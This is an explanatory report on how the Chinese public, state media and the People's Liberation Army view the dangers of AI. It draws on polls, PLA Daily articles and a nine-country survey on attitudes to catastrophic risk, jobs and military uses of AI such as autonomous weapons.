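# How the Chinese Public and Military See the Dangers of AI

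## Who speaks about AI danger in China, and what open sources can show

China and the United States lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are building AI into their weapons, supply lines and command posts. People in China discuss AI's dangers in polls, on social media, in state newspapers, at scientific meetings, in military journals and in UN negotiations. Their views matter abroad because a worldwide limit on dangerous AI, or on AI weapons, would achieve little without China's participation. These views are easy to misread because the speakers often have different dangers in mind and answer to different superiors, and those closest to the military publish only what an editor or a Party committee has cleared.

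### Two kinds of danger

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, the collapse of societies or human extinction. Many accounts of it focus on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The worry is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control could happen in a civilian laboratory in peacetime, with no enemy involved.

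The dangers of military AI are more ordinary. A targeting program could mistake a bus for a missile launcher. An enemy could feed false data to the software that advises a general. Two automated defence systems could react to each other faster than any officer can follow, turning a skirmish into a war. None of this requires a very capable system, and a less capable one may well be worse.

A person can fear one of these dangers without fearing the other. For example, an engineer who regards AGI as fantasy may still distrust the image-recognition software in a missile. Gittings (2024), in *China's Perception of Existential Risk*, left AI out of a study of how China sees threats to human survival because he did not rank it with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. He made one exception for the chance that misapplied AI might set off a nuclear war, which involves both kinds of danger.

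A speaker's occupation matters too. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the American research institute RAND reviewed more than 100 pieces that PLA-linked journals and Chinese news media published between January 2024 and July 2025. The military authors worried about scarce data, officers who do not understand AI, hidden backdoors and errors that no human would make. They wrote little about AI slipping out of control, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or the escalation of wars. Wang and colleagues could not tell why. PLA researchers may not see these risks or care about them, they may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or the PLA may leave them to civilian experts, some of whom do write about them. The gap is also hard to interpret because the journals reviewed include technical titles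 such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, which would be unlikely to discuss human extinction in any country.

### Whom each speaker answers to

Ordinary people answer to nobody for their opinions, but pollsters choose the questions, and respondents may not always answer frankly. Online commentators answer to the platforms, whose moderators delete posts under state rules. Civilian officials answer to their ministries and, above these, to the Communist Party. Scientists can speak more freely, especially on technical questions, but most of them work for universities, institutes or companies that need the state's goodwill. Diplomats have very little freedom, since they present positions that Beijing has approved. Kania (2020) points out in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the definition of autonomous weapons they have put forward at the UN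 is convoluted enough to leave out the weapons that most militaries are actually developing.

Chinese state media outlets differ in authority. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. *Global Times*, which foreign reporters often quote for its nationalism, is subordinate to *People's Daily* but commercial. 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* cites the China scholar Alice Miller's view that, for this reason, nothing in *Global Times* is authoritative in any meaningful sense.

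PLA Daily, by contrast, is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and nothing appears in it without authorization (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). It sells subscriptions, but it is part of the armed forces' political and information apparatus, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026). The same source reports that the paper's managers declared that neither the paper nor its staff had engaged in any business in 2025.

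The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party rather than of the Chinese state. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chairs the Central Military Commission. Purges have left General Zhang Shengmin as its only other member (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026). Professors at the PLA's National Defense University, who write many of the best-known articles on AI and war, work directly under this commission. Since March 2026, the Regulations on Military Theory Work have also given each unit's Party committee overall responsibility for its work on military theory. The PLA has not published the full text, so Tang (2026) pieced the rules together in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* from a press release, a ministry spokesman's explanation and articles in PLA Daily.

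### Intelligentized warfare, the third stage

Most of what PLA authors write about AI fits a three-stage scheme that Wang and colleagues describe. Mechanization gives the army modern weapons that match those of other major militaries in quantity and quality. Informatization draws digital data from those weapons and connects them. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI, because the connected weapons produce more information than people can manage and because automation speeds up decisions. In an artillery regiment, for example, mechanization provides self-propelled guns, informatization lets a drone send them target coordinates over a network, and intelligentization adds software that sifts the pictures from fifty drones and proposes which gun should hit which target.

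The stages overlap. In a 2017 speech to the Party's congress, Xi said the PLA should achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and he also called for faster intelligentization. The final goal is a world-class military by mid-century. Yet as of mid-2024 the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) thinks the term is deliberately vague.

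Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's name for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. The related term "military intelligentization" is broader and covers military uses of AI in general. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) read 52 articles from Party, government and military outlets and found that most writers described intelligentized warfare without defining it. They concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of what such a war would fundamentally be.

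The scheme affects what counts as a danger. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap in military technology. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. On this view, the main danger is falling behind in AI. PLA authors do complain, sometimes sharply, that AI systems are untrustworthy, but they usually do so when advising how to reach the third stage and seldom argue against entering it.

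### Words that do not quite match

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, a definition close to the US Defense Department's. Chinese military writers also use the term (自主武器), but Kania found that they more often write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器). The PLA's official dictionary had defined an AI weapon by 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania thinks the preference reflects interest in how smart the weapon is. Writers probably also take the adjective "intelligentized" from the three-stage scheme and apply it to any weapon of the new era.

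The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the operator does, while the Chinese definition of an intelligentized weapon depends on what the machine can do, so a weapon can meet one definition without meeting the other. A missile that uses AI to recognise ships, but flies only when an officer releases it against a chosen ship, is intelligentized but not autonomous. A simple weapon can act on its own without any AI. Researchers who search Chinese journals only for "autonomous weapons" will therefore miss much of the discussion, and translating every "intelligentized weapon" as "killer robot" will lead them to count far too many.

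On the human's role, Chinese and Western writers share a vocabulary. Suppose a drone has found what its software takes for an enemy truck.

- With a human *in* the loop, the drone waits, and fires only if an operator approves.
- With a human *on* the loop, it goes ahead by itself, but an operator is watching and can call it off.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the operator launches the drone and plays no further part. It hunts, picks the truck and strikes.

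A decision-support system might put the truck on a list of proposed targets for a person to accept or reject, but the system does not fire weapons itself.

Terms for catastrophe translate less well. The usual Chinese for "existential risk" is 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*), and Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found it mostly in translations and summaries of foreign work, such as a long 2022 newspaper review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future. Official English versions can mislead. In 2023 China's State Council published a document whose English text calls the survival of human civilization "an existential issue", but the Chinese adjective is 现实 (*xianshi*), which means "actual" or "realistic". Counting the word "existential" in such translations would therefore measure the translators' habits. Gittings still found the passage striking,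 reasonably, because it does raise the question of whether civilization can survive.

失控 (*shikong*) is an everyday Chinese word for loss of control. People use it for a skidding car, a lost temper or a machine that nobody can switch off. Only the context shows whether a writer means a drone with a broken radio link or an AI that has escaped its makers' control.

"AGI" is the most misleading of these terms. The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as the tools a ministry wants factories to adopt. Foreign analysts have cited policy documents as evidence of a Chinese race to AGI when the second meaning fits those documents better.

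### Which texts carry weight

Beijing publishes no ranking of its own texts, so foreign analysts have inferred one from practice. A text's rank depends roughly on who has to endorse it.

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Party congress reports | Xi Jinping and the Party leadership | Xi's call in 2017 for faster intelligentization |
| Regulations, plans and white papers | The Central Military Commission or the government | The Regulations on Military Theory Work |
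| Reference works from PLA institutes | Teams of military scholars | *The Science of Military Strategy* |
| Editorials in PLA Daily | The newspaper, as the commission's organ | The yearly editorial on Army Day |
| Signed articles in PLA Daily | The author, with the editors' permission | An article of January 2025 on AGI and war |
| Signed articles in journals | The author | A paper in *Tactical Missile Technology* |

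Specialists disagree about the middle of such lists. *People's Daily* runs commentaries under the name Zhong Sheng (钟声), a pun on "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), the scholar Michael Swaine first classed them as "quasi-authoritative", then moved them down to the upper end of the non-authoritative category. There is less disagreement about the bottom. PLA officers who theorize grandly about information warfare are easy to find but often speak only for themselves, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*. *The Science of Military Strategy*, compiled by the PLA's Academy of Military Science, carries more weight. Erickson's *Observations on PLA Studies* quotes Peter Mattis's complaint that English-language reports nevertheless rely more on retired officers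 and academics than on senior commanders.

Repetition can make up for some of this. RAND's *Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea* notes that isolated articles often lack authority, while long-term trends can reflect shifts in official thinking. Lim applies a similar rule to AI, using more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from 2018 to mid-2026. A position the newspaper prints year after year is evidence of what the PLA has committed itself to, though not of what officers privately believe. Lim is similarly cautious about silence. If a subject never comes up, the military may have missed it or may have forbidden it, and the newspaper alone cannot show which.

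Xi's speeches are binding but contain almost no detail. Problems with military AI are discussed in journal articles, which have no such authority. Bresnick studied 59 papers from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12; the other 11 had different affiliations or none that Bresnick could identify. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so he counted a recommendation that China develop some technology as a sign that the writer thought China was weak in it. That is a reasonable way to read cautious people, though it may count some routine suggestions as admissions of weakness. Bresnick doubts that these writers set out to deceive, since they write mainly for Chinese colleagues. However, many of them may not know what the PLA has built, and he does not claim that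 anyone in command listens to them.

### What one signed article can establish

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily carried a full-page article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025), two scholars at the National Defense University. They wrote out the ambiguous Chinese phrase for AGI once and then used the English abbreviation, so they fairly clearly meant the transformative kind. They asked whether people could still supervise an AI that surpassed them, cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's doubts about this, and called the question worthy of deep reflection.

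The article shows that by early 2025 loss of control was a permissible subject in the military's own newspaper, and that well-placed people took it seriously. Hu was a major general who designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, and Xi personally signed an order commending him. The article's English translator concludes that it would be wrong to assume the top leadership doesn't think strategically about AGI. That may be true, but the article is weak evidence for it. Hu teaches and advises commanders, which makes him the kind of author Mattis warns against over-quoting. The translator also found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to procurement and the practical use of models such as DeepSeek's.

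In their article, Rong and Hu want AI to remain under human control, but they also tell readers to embrace AGI boldly and to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with it. A reader could quote the article selectively to show either that the PLA fears AGI or that it means to race for it, but neither position is policy. In April 2026, a commentary in the same newspaper used the US-Israeli war on Iran as an example to urge the PLA to integrate AI faster, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*.

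## How people in China weigh AI's benefits against its dangers

Pollsters have found for years that people in China expect more good from AI than Americans and Europeans do. Most of these polls cover products, jobs or trust. Few cover catastrophe, and the most detailed of those included only students at two universities in Beijing. A survey of Chinese internet users from early 2026 helps fill this gap, and its results suggest that the Chinese public is more worried about AI than headlines imply.

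### Where the optimism figures come from

In a widely quoted comparison, 84% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products, against 38% of Americans. It is credited to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, but the figures come from the polling company Ipsos, which questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese data separately, and they may not appear in the company's own reports, so outsiders will find them harder to check.

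Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements, including that products and services using AI make them excited and that they make them nervous. Many people agreed with both. China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people who said they were excited, and less than half in each country said they were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. These statements don't cover catastrophic risks, and someone who loves a translation app can still think that AI may one day get out of hand.

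A more useful question in the same series is whether AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks. In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that they do, the highest share anywhere, compared with 35% of Americans, according to figures that Corvino and Li quote in *Survey* (2024). Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese share rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025, which would put it at about 87%. That fits the figures in *China's Last Bus*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, which puts China above 85% and the United States below 45%. So Americans have become a little more positive about AI, but the gap between the two countries has hardly narrowed.

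In September 2026, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reported a lower figure, with 69% of Chinese people thinking AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Xinhua, the state news agency, credited only "a recent survey" and gave no pollster, sample size or American figure, so the number is of little use until someone identifies the poll. The difference between 69% and 87% doesn't show that Chinese optimism is collapsing, because "risks" is a stronger word than "drawbacks" and the samples may have nothing in common.

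In the 2025 Trust Barometer, a yearly survey of confidence in institutions by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. The difference is in the same direction as in Ipsos's findings, but a general question about trust doesn't show what people trust AI to do. Respondents could be thinking of a navigation app or a medical diagnosis.

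The newest Ipsos report, *Asia leads the world in AI optimism* (2026), has similar results. Ipsos reports that half of AI users in China do not check the AI's work, and that people there are especially likely to trust AI more than they trust other people. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) covers a poll by the London consultancy Public First, which questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about Chinese and American AI. The poll did not include China, so it shows only what foreigners think. More of them distrusted Chinese AI than trusted it, by eight percentage points.

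### Worry about work

The Chinese public likes AI products but is anxious about jobs. In a report published in August 2026 by Tencent's survey unit and a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, 62.0% of respondents feared that people who know AI better would replace them (刘, 2026, *AI会不会抢走工作？*, "Will AI take away jobs?"). Fewer feared that AI itself would replace them. People who fear being replaced by more skilled users hurry to learn the tools, which can look like enthusiasm. In July the news site Semafor reported that the phrase "AI anxiety" was spreading on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Chinese users had also rushed to install OpenClaw, an AI agent that operates a computer by itself, and a technology analyst thought their motive was closer to career panic than to enthusiasm.

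Zhou (2026) reported in *China Daily* on a Fudan International School of Finance survey of fairly wealthy parents. Four out of five feared that AI would hurt their children's job prospects, and 20% had no idea how to prepare. These families are richer and better educated than most, so the results don't represent the whole country. But online polls usually over-represent the same urban, educated class, so it is hard to attribute the optimism in those polls to respondents having nothing to fear from AI.

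It is unclear whether the worry is growing. Wong (2026), in *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security*, reported in October that anxiety over automation was quickly overtaking environmental concerns in Chinese public opinion. Showing this would require asking similar people the same question on at least two dates, and Wong's headline and summary mention no survey. The Tencent and Fudan figures each cover only one point in time. The only repeated measure available is Ipsos's question on benefits and drawbacks. Answers to it became more optimistic, but the data end in spring 2025, before the alarm over jobs in 2026.

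Officials' actions provide better evidence. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast they bring AI into labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, says no body of that rank had asked so plainly for slower adoption before, though the policy as a whole still favours spreading AI. Reporters had been finding anxious workers for months, as in ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026). Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes an earlier complaint, from June 2024, when a taxi company in Wuhan accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of its drivers with robotaxis. So worry about automation has probably risen, but no published trend shows by how much.

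### What students at two elite universities thought in 2024

Between 18 and 20 April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, and asked them directly about catastrophe. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and their graduates often go on to run ministries and companies. The researchers recruited students through "Treehole", a pair of online forums open only to current students, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80) through WeChat. They borrowed much of their wording from American polls, mostly from 2023, so that they could compare the answers.

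| Statement or question | Students in Beijing | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agreed, 7% disagreed | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| Pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| Worry about AI's effects on one's own life | 49% little or none, 31% concerned | 72% little or none |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% agreed, 6% disagreed | 55–82% in favour, depending on the wording |
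| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought it very or somewhat likely |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agreed, 33% disagreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |

The students were much less afraid of extinction than Americans (17% versus 44%), though some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. The American pollster YouGov asked how likely AI was to end the human race, while the students said whether they agreed that it could pose such a threat. Another American group, Rethink Priorities, got lower estimates than YouGov when it asked about extinction within 10 or 50 years.

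The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as the least likely of five causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question a year earlier, though the Chinese result is often taken as a sign of complacency. The students' ranking of the risks of AI alone suggests that they did not ignore the danger. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, with 27% of first choices, and existential risk came second. When lower choices were also counted, existential risk came third, just behind misinformation. It ranked above inequality, political tension and bias by both measures.

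The row on everyday worry stands out because fewer students than American adults were unconcerned about AI's effects on their own lives, even though the students were more optimistic about AI. Students facing a hard job market had reason to worry, and older Chinese adults might have answered differently.

They also preferred regulating AI to halting its development. Earlier results from the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group run by the scientist Zeng Yi, show the same preference in a different Chinese sample. Only 27.4% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, and 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models. But 90.8% supported requiring an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services.

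Of the students, 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7% agreed. Corvino and Li had no American poll with the same question, so they used two polls of Americans from late 2023 as the nearest comparison. In these, 59% supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 71% disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China.

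These findings are dated, because the survey is more than two and a half years old and came long before the AI agents that set off the career panic of 2026. It also covers what Corvino and Li acknowledge is an elite within an elite. Even within this group, students at Tsinghua, the more technical of the two campuses, were less inclined to think that AI would overtake human intelligence.

### A newer and broader measure

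*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the best broader data, from a survey of nine countries and territories. The survey was mainly about military AI but also covered opinions on AI in general. Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet-using adults in each place between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, sex and region. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

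| Statement (average score, 1–7) | China | Taiwan | US | UK | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity | 4.89 | 5.33 | 5.59 | 5.60 | 5.03 | 4.85 |
| As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | 4.20 | 5.11 | 5.27 | 5.34 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment | 4.67 | 5.29 | 5.23 | 5.36 | 4.49 | 5.10 |
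| AI will greatly expand our economy | 5.36 | 5.23 | 4.68 | 4.51 | 4.44 | 4.45 |
| AI will help humanity to deal with existential threats | 5.14 | 5.03 | 4.44 | 4.24 | 4.15 | 4.50 |

Chinese respondents were less worried about humanity's survival than Americans, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The difference is real but moderate, less than half the typical spread of answers within either country. The average Chinese answer was still well on the side of agreement, and practically the same as the Italian one. Of four statements about AI's risks, Chinese respondents agreed most with the one about humanity's survival, ahead of those about unemployment, the manipulation of voters and losing control over their lives.

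The wording probably raised agreement. It is easier to agree that *unchecked* AI *could* be dangerous than that AI as it now exists probably will be. The Chinese version literally refers to uncontrolled AI development that may threaten "the survival of humanity", which avoids the trouble with the word "existential" but makes agreement easier still. The German version is stronger than either because it says unchecked AI *will* be such a threat, which may have lowered the German score. Jungherr and colleagues warn that averages on their military questions are only roughly comparable between countries, and the same caution makes sense here.

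This result and the 17% of students in 2024 don't show that fear of AI has risen sharply in China. One survey covered students and the other adults of all ages, the questions differed, and a mean score cannot be turned into a percentage. The newer survey does show that a broad sample of Chinese internet users agrees, on average, that AI could endanger humanity if nobody controls it. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) described high optimism among both policymakers and the public. That optimism is real, but it doesn't rest on a belief that the danger is impossible.

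China and the United States differ most, by more than a full point, on losing control over our lives. China scored lowest of the nine countries on this item, well below Finland, the next lowest at 4.74. The Chinese wording refers to people losing control of their own lives as AI comes to dominate decisions, not to an AI that nobody can shut down. It might bring to mind a loan refused by a computer or a courier's route set by an app.

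### Why so many people in China are optimistic

The simplest explanation is that people in China find AI useful, and this has decent support. In Ipsos data reported by Stanford HAI, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, against 56% worldwide. A study of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that more than 80% of employees in China regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. People who use a tool every day and benefit from it tend to think well of it.

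However, using AI heavily does not always make people less nervous about it. More than 80% of Indian employees also used AI regularly, and nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points in one year, the sharpest increase anywhere. People may also use AI because they are already optimistic about it, or because their employers require it.

A second explanation is economic. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, starts from the different economic outlooks and job prospects of young people in the two countries. Young Chinese people whose parents grew much richer as new technology spread might well expect AI to make them richer too. Memories of past growth could plausibly explain Chinese optimism, and Chinese respondents did have the higher expectations of growth in the nine-country survey. Present conditions explain it less well, because optimism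 rose between 2022 and 2025, while Semafor describes high youth unemployment and a struggling economy even before AI agents spread. Optimism also doesn't require fast growth from a low base, since Singapore is rich and is among the optimistic countries.

Trust in government is harder to test. People may fear AI less if they expect the state to keep it in order, and Xinhua includes "stronger legal safeguards" among its own explanations. Trust could also explain why the students surveyed were very optimistic about AI, yet almost all supported regulation. Corvino and Li point out that in other countries, people who are optimistic about AI tend to want less regulation. The Chinese students may have seen regulation as something the government does competently, rather than something that slows AI down. Survey results from other countries also fit this explanation. Only 31% of Americans trusted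 their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country Ipsos surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore, where people were optimistic about AI.

Polls in China are least reliable when they measure trust in government. When Jungherr and colleagues asked how far people trusted various powers to behave responsibly in the world, Chinese respondents gave their own country 6.17 out of 7, while Americans gave theirs 4.64. Some of that difference must reflect sincere opinion, but nobody can tell from the scores how much.

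Taiwan offers the best test of whether culture, the explanation commentators most readily give, accounts for mainland attitudes to AI. People in Taiwan share a written language and much of their cultural inheritance with mainlanders, but live under a different government with a free press. In the nine-country survey, their hopes for AI were close to those of mainlanders, but their fears about survival, unemployment and control over their lives were much closer to those of Americans. If Chinese culture made people relaxed about technology, it should have lowered fears in Taiwan too. Something specific to the mainland, perhaps its politics, media or recent history, seems to keep fears down there, though one comparison can't show which. People in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand are also optimistic about AI despite their very different traditions, which is another reason to doubt that culture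 explains much.

Asterisk's essay accepts that Chinese enthusiasm for AI seems real, but argues that hope and dread can look the same from outside in people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who believes AI is coming whatever anyone wants has little to gain from opposing it and a good deal to gain from adopting it early. Such a worker would say AI is useful even if they also feared it. If this attitude were common, we would expect many people to worry about colleagues with better AI skills, as 62% do.

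### How far to trust the answers

Surveys could overstate how optimistic the Chinese public is about AI if respondents do not represent the population, tend to agree with any statement they are given, or are afraid to say what they think.

Online panels consist of people who have signed up to take surveys for small rewards. They are likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and Stanford HAI warns of this for the Melbourne and KPMG study, especially in emerging economies. In the nine-country survey, Ipsos used quotas to correct for age, sex and region, though it loosened them slightly in China and Taiwan to finish on time. The quotas could not correct for the absence of people who are not online. In the Chinese sample, 6.4% had a master's degree or more, compared with closer to 1% of all Chinese adults.

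It is uncertain how much skewed survey panels affect the results. The Melbourne and KPMG study still found differences between countries after adjusting for age and education, so the skew is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But these adjustments can't correct for the absence of people who never go online, and there is no good evidence on what they think about AI. They may be indifferent to it or know little about it.

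Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with a survey statement regardless of its content. If Chinese respondents did this more than others, they would agree more both that AI brings benefits and that it brings dangers. But in the nine-country survey they had the highest average on benefits and the lowest on risks, and in the Ipsos polls they were highly excited without being unusually nervous. The students were also willing to disagree. Corvino and Li phrased the statement about the United States so that anyone who favoured cooperation had to disagree with it, and 60.7% did. Acquiescence may add a few points to the 80% and the 85%, but it cannot explain this pattern.

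Fear is a more serious problem, and political scientists have tried to measure it in China with *list experiments*. A researcher gives half of the respondents a list of, say, three harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Communist Party. Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, but if the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, about 60% of the second group must have agreed with the sensitive one. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, used this method in an online survey and found that direct questions overstated support for the government by roughly 25 percentage points. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found support for the Party above 90% with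 direct questions and between 50% and 70% with lists.

Those experiments concerned loyalty to the Party, a far more sensitive subject than chatbots, so it would be wrong to subtract 25 points from the Ipsos figures. But the government has declared AI a national priority, which makes enthusiasm the safer answer, especially on more political questions. Corvino and Li single out their own questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority answers matched the government's position. Their respondents also had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and a WeChat account is normally linked to a phone number registered in its owner's real name, so some may have doubted the promise of anonymity.

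Two details suggest that respondents were not simply answering out of fear. The students chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the most worrying risk of AI, which could be taken as criticism of a government that runs surveillance cameras, though some may have been thinking of companies. Chinese respondents also rarely avoided a question. In the nine-country survey, 945 out of 1,000 rated the statement about humanity's survival, compared with 894 Americans. On the more sensitive military items, only 6.6% of Chinese respondents said they could not assess any of them, against 28.5% in France. But willingness to answer is weak evidence of candour, because a frightened person may find it safer to give an approved opinion than to refuse. The results most open to doubt are therefore those that match approved opinions, namely the 85% who wanted their government to regulate AI and the 60.7% who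 thought that safe AI needs cooperation with the United States. The figure for regulation is somewhat more credible because 82% also wanted it in one American poll, where respondents had no reason to be afraid.

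## Whether the Chinese public accepts AI weapons

Chinese internet users, on average, approved of all six military uses of AI described to them in a survey in early 2026, including a system that kills by itself. They approved of that system least, as did people in the eight other places surveyed. Jungherr and colleagues added the questions on military AI to a broader nine-country survey of digital technology and AI. There is little other evidence. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Of these, 8.4% covered China and 28.3% covered the United States, and only 29 studies dealt with security in any country.

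### Six uses of AI in war

The survey's 9,000 respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Jungherr and colleagues chose uses that differ in whether the AI takes part in killing and in how much it decides without a person.

| Use of AI (average score, 1–7) | Lethal? | Study's label | China | Taiwan | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Decision support | 5.50 | 5.40 | 5.22 | 5.33 |
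| Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | No | Human in the loop | 5.47 | 5.33 | 5.15 | 5.10 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Autonomous | 5.52 | 5.36 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | Decision support | 5.41 | 5.38 | 4.85 | 4.92 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Yes | Human in the loop | 5.40 | 5.28 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
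| Runs a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Autonomous | 4.98 | 5.06 | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| All six uses | | | 5.39 | 5.30 | 4.88 | 4.83 |

China had the highest average of the nine places for every use except the last, where Taiwan was slightly ahead. Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of the scale as 3.5, but the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4. The error makes little difference, because every average is still on the side of approval except the British score of 3.89 for the autonomous defence system.

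People everywhere preferred the non-lethal uses, but the preference was weaker in China and Taiwan than in the United States and Germany. Averaged across the three uses of each kind, lethal uses scored 0.23 points lower than non-lethal ones in China and 0.12 lower in Taiwan, compared with 0.46 in the United States and 0.49 in Germany. This is not a divide between Asia and the West, since the gap was 0.17 points in Spain, smaller than in China, and 0.27 in Italy.

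Most of the gap between Chinese ratings of lethal and non-lethal uses comes from the autonomous system. Chinese respondents rated AI that picks bombing targets or suggests attacks only about 0.1 points below the non-lethal uses, while Americans rated it nearly 0.3 points below. Both groups rated a system that acts without a person lower still, by another 0.42 points in China and 0.52 in the United States. Chinese answers varied less, and relative to the spread of answers in each country, the Chinese drop was at least as large as the American one. So Chinese respondents seem to care less than Americans about whether AI helps to kill people, but about as much about whether a human makes the decision.

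The study's label "human in the loop" is a little misleading. The software in both uses with that label only gives advice, so both are decision-support systems. None of the six uses in the survey is a weapon that aims by itself and waits for permission to fire, or one that an operator watches and can call off. Much of the argument about human control is about such weapons, and the survey didn't measure what Chinese people think of them.

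### A defence system or a killer robot

The description of the autonomous system was also mild. It is a battlefield defence system, and the "enemy units" it destroys could be people or empty drones. The Chinese translation is milder still, because a system that does not *need* human intervention (无需人为干预) may still allow it. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections would have mattered more if they had described an offensive weapon.

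The same respondents also said how far they agreed with three blunter statements.

| Statement (average score, 1–7) | China | Taiwan | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control | 5.49 | 5.71 | 6.05 | 6.17 |
| Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms | 4.80 | 5.10 | 5.16 | 5.58 |
| Using lethal autonomous weapon systems is morally unacceptable | 4.98 | 5.36 | 5.15 | 5.65 |

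Taken together, Chinese objections were the weakest of the nine, but the average respondent still agreed with all three statements. The Chinese average for calling lethal autonomous weapons unacceptable was 4.98, the same as for calling the autonomous defence system appropriate, so many people must have agreed with both. Spaniards also tended to agree with both, scoring 5.71 on the first and 4.87 on the second. Perhaps respondents thought it was wrong for a machine to hunt people but fine for one to shoot back at attackers. Some may not have noticed that the two questions were about the same kind of weapon.

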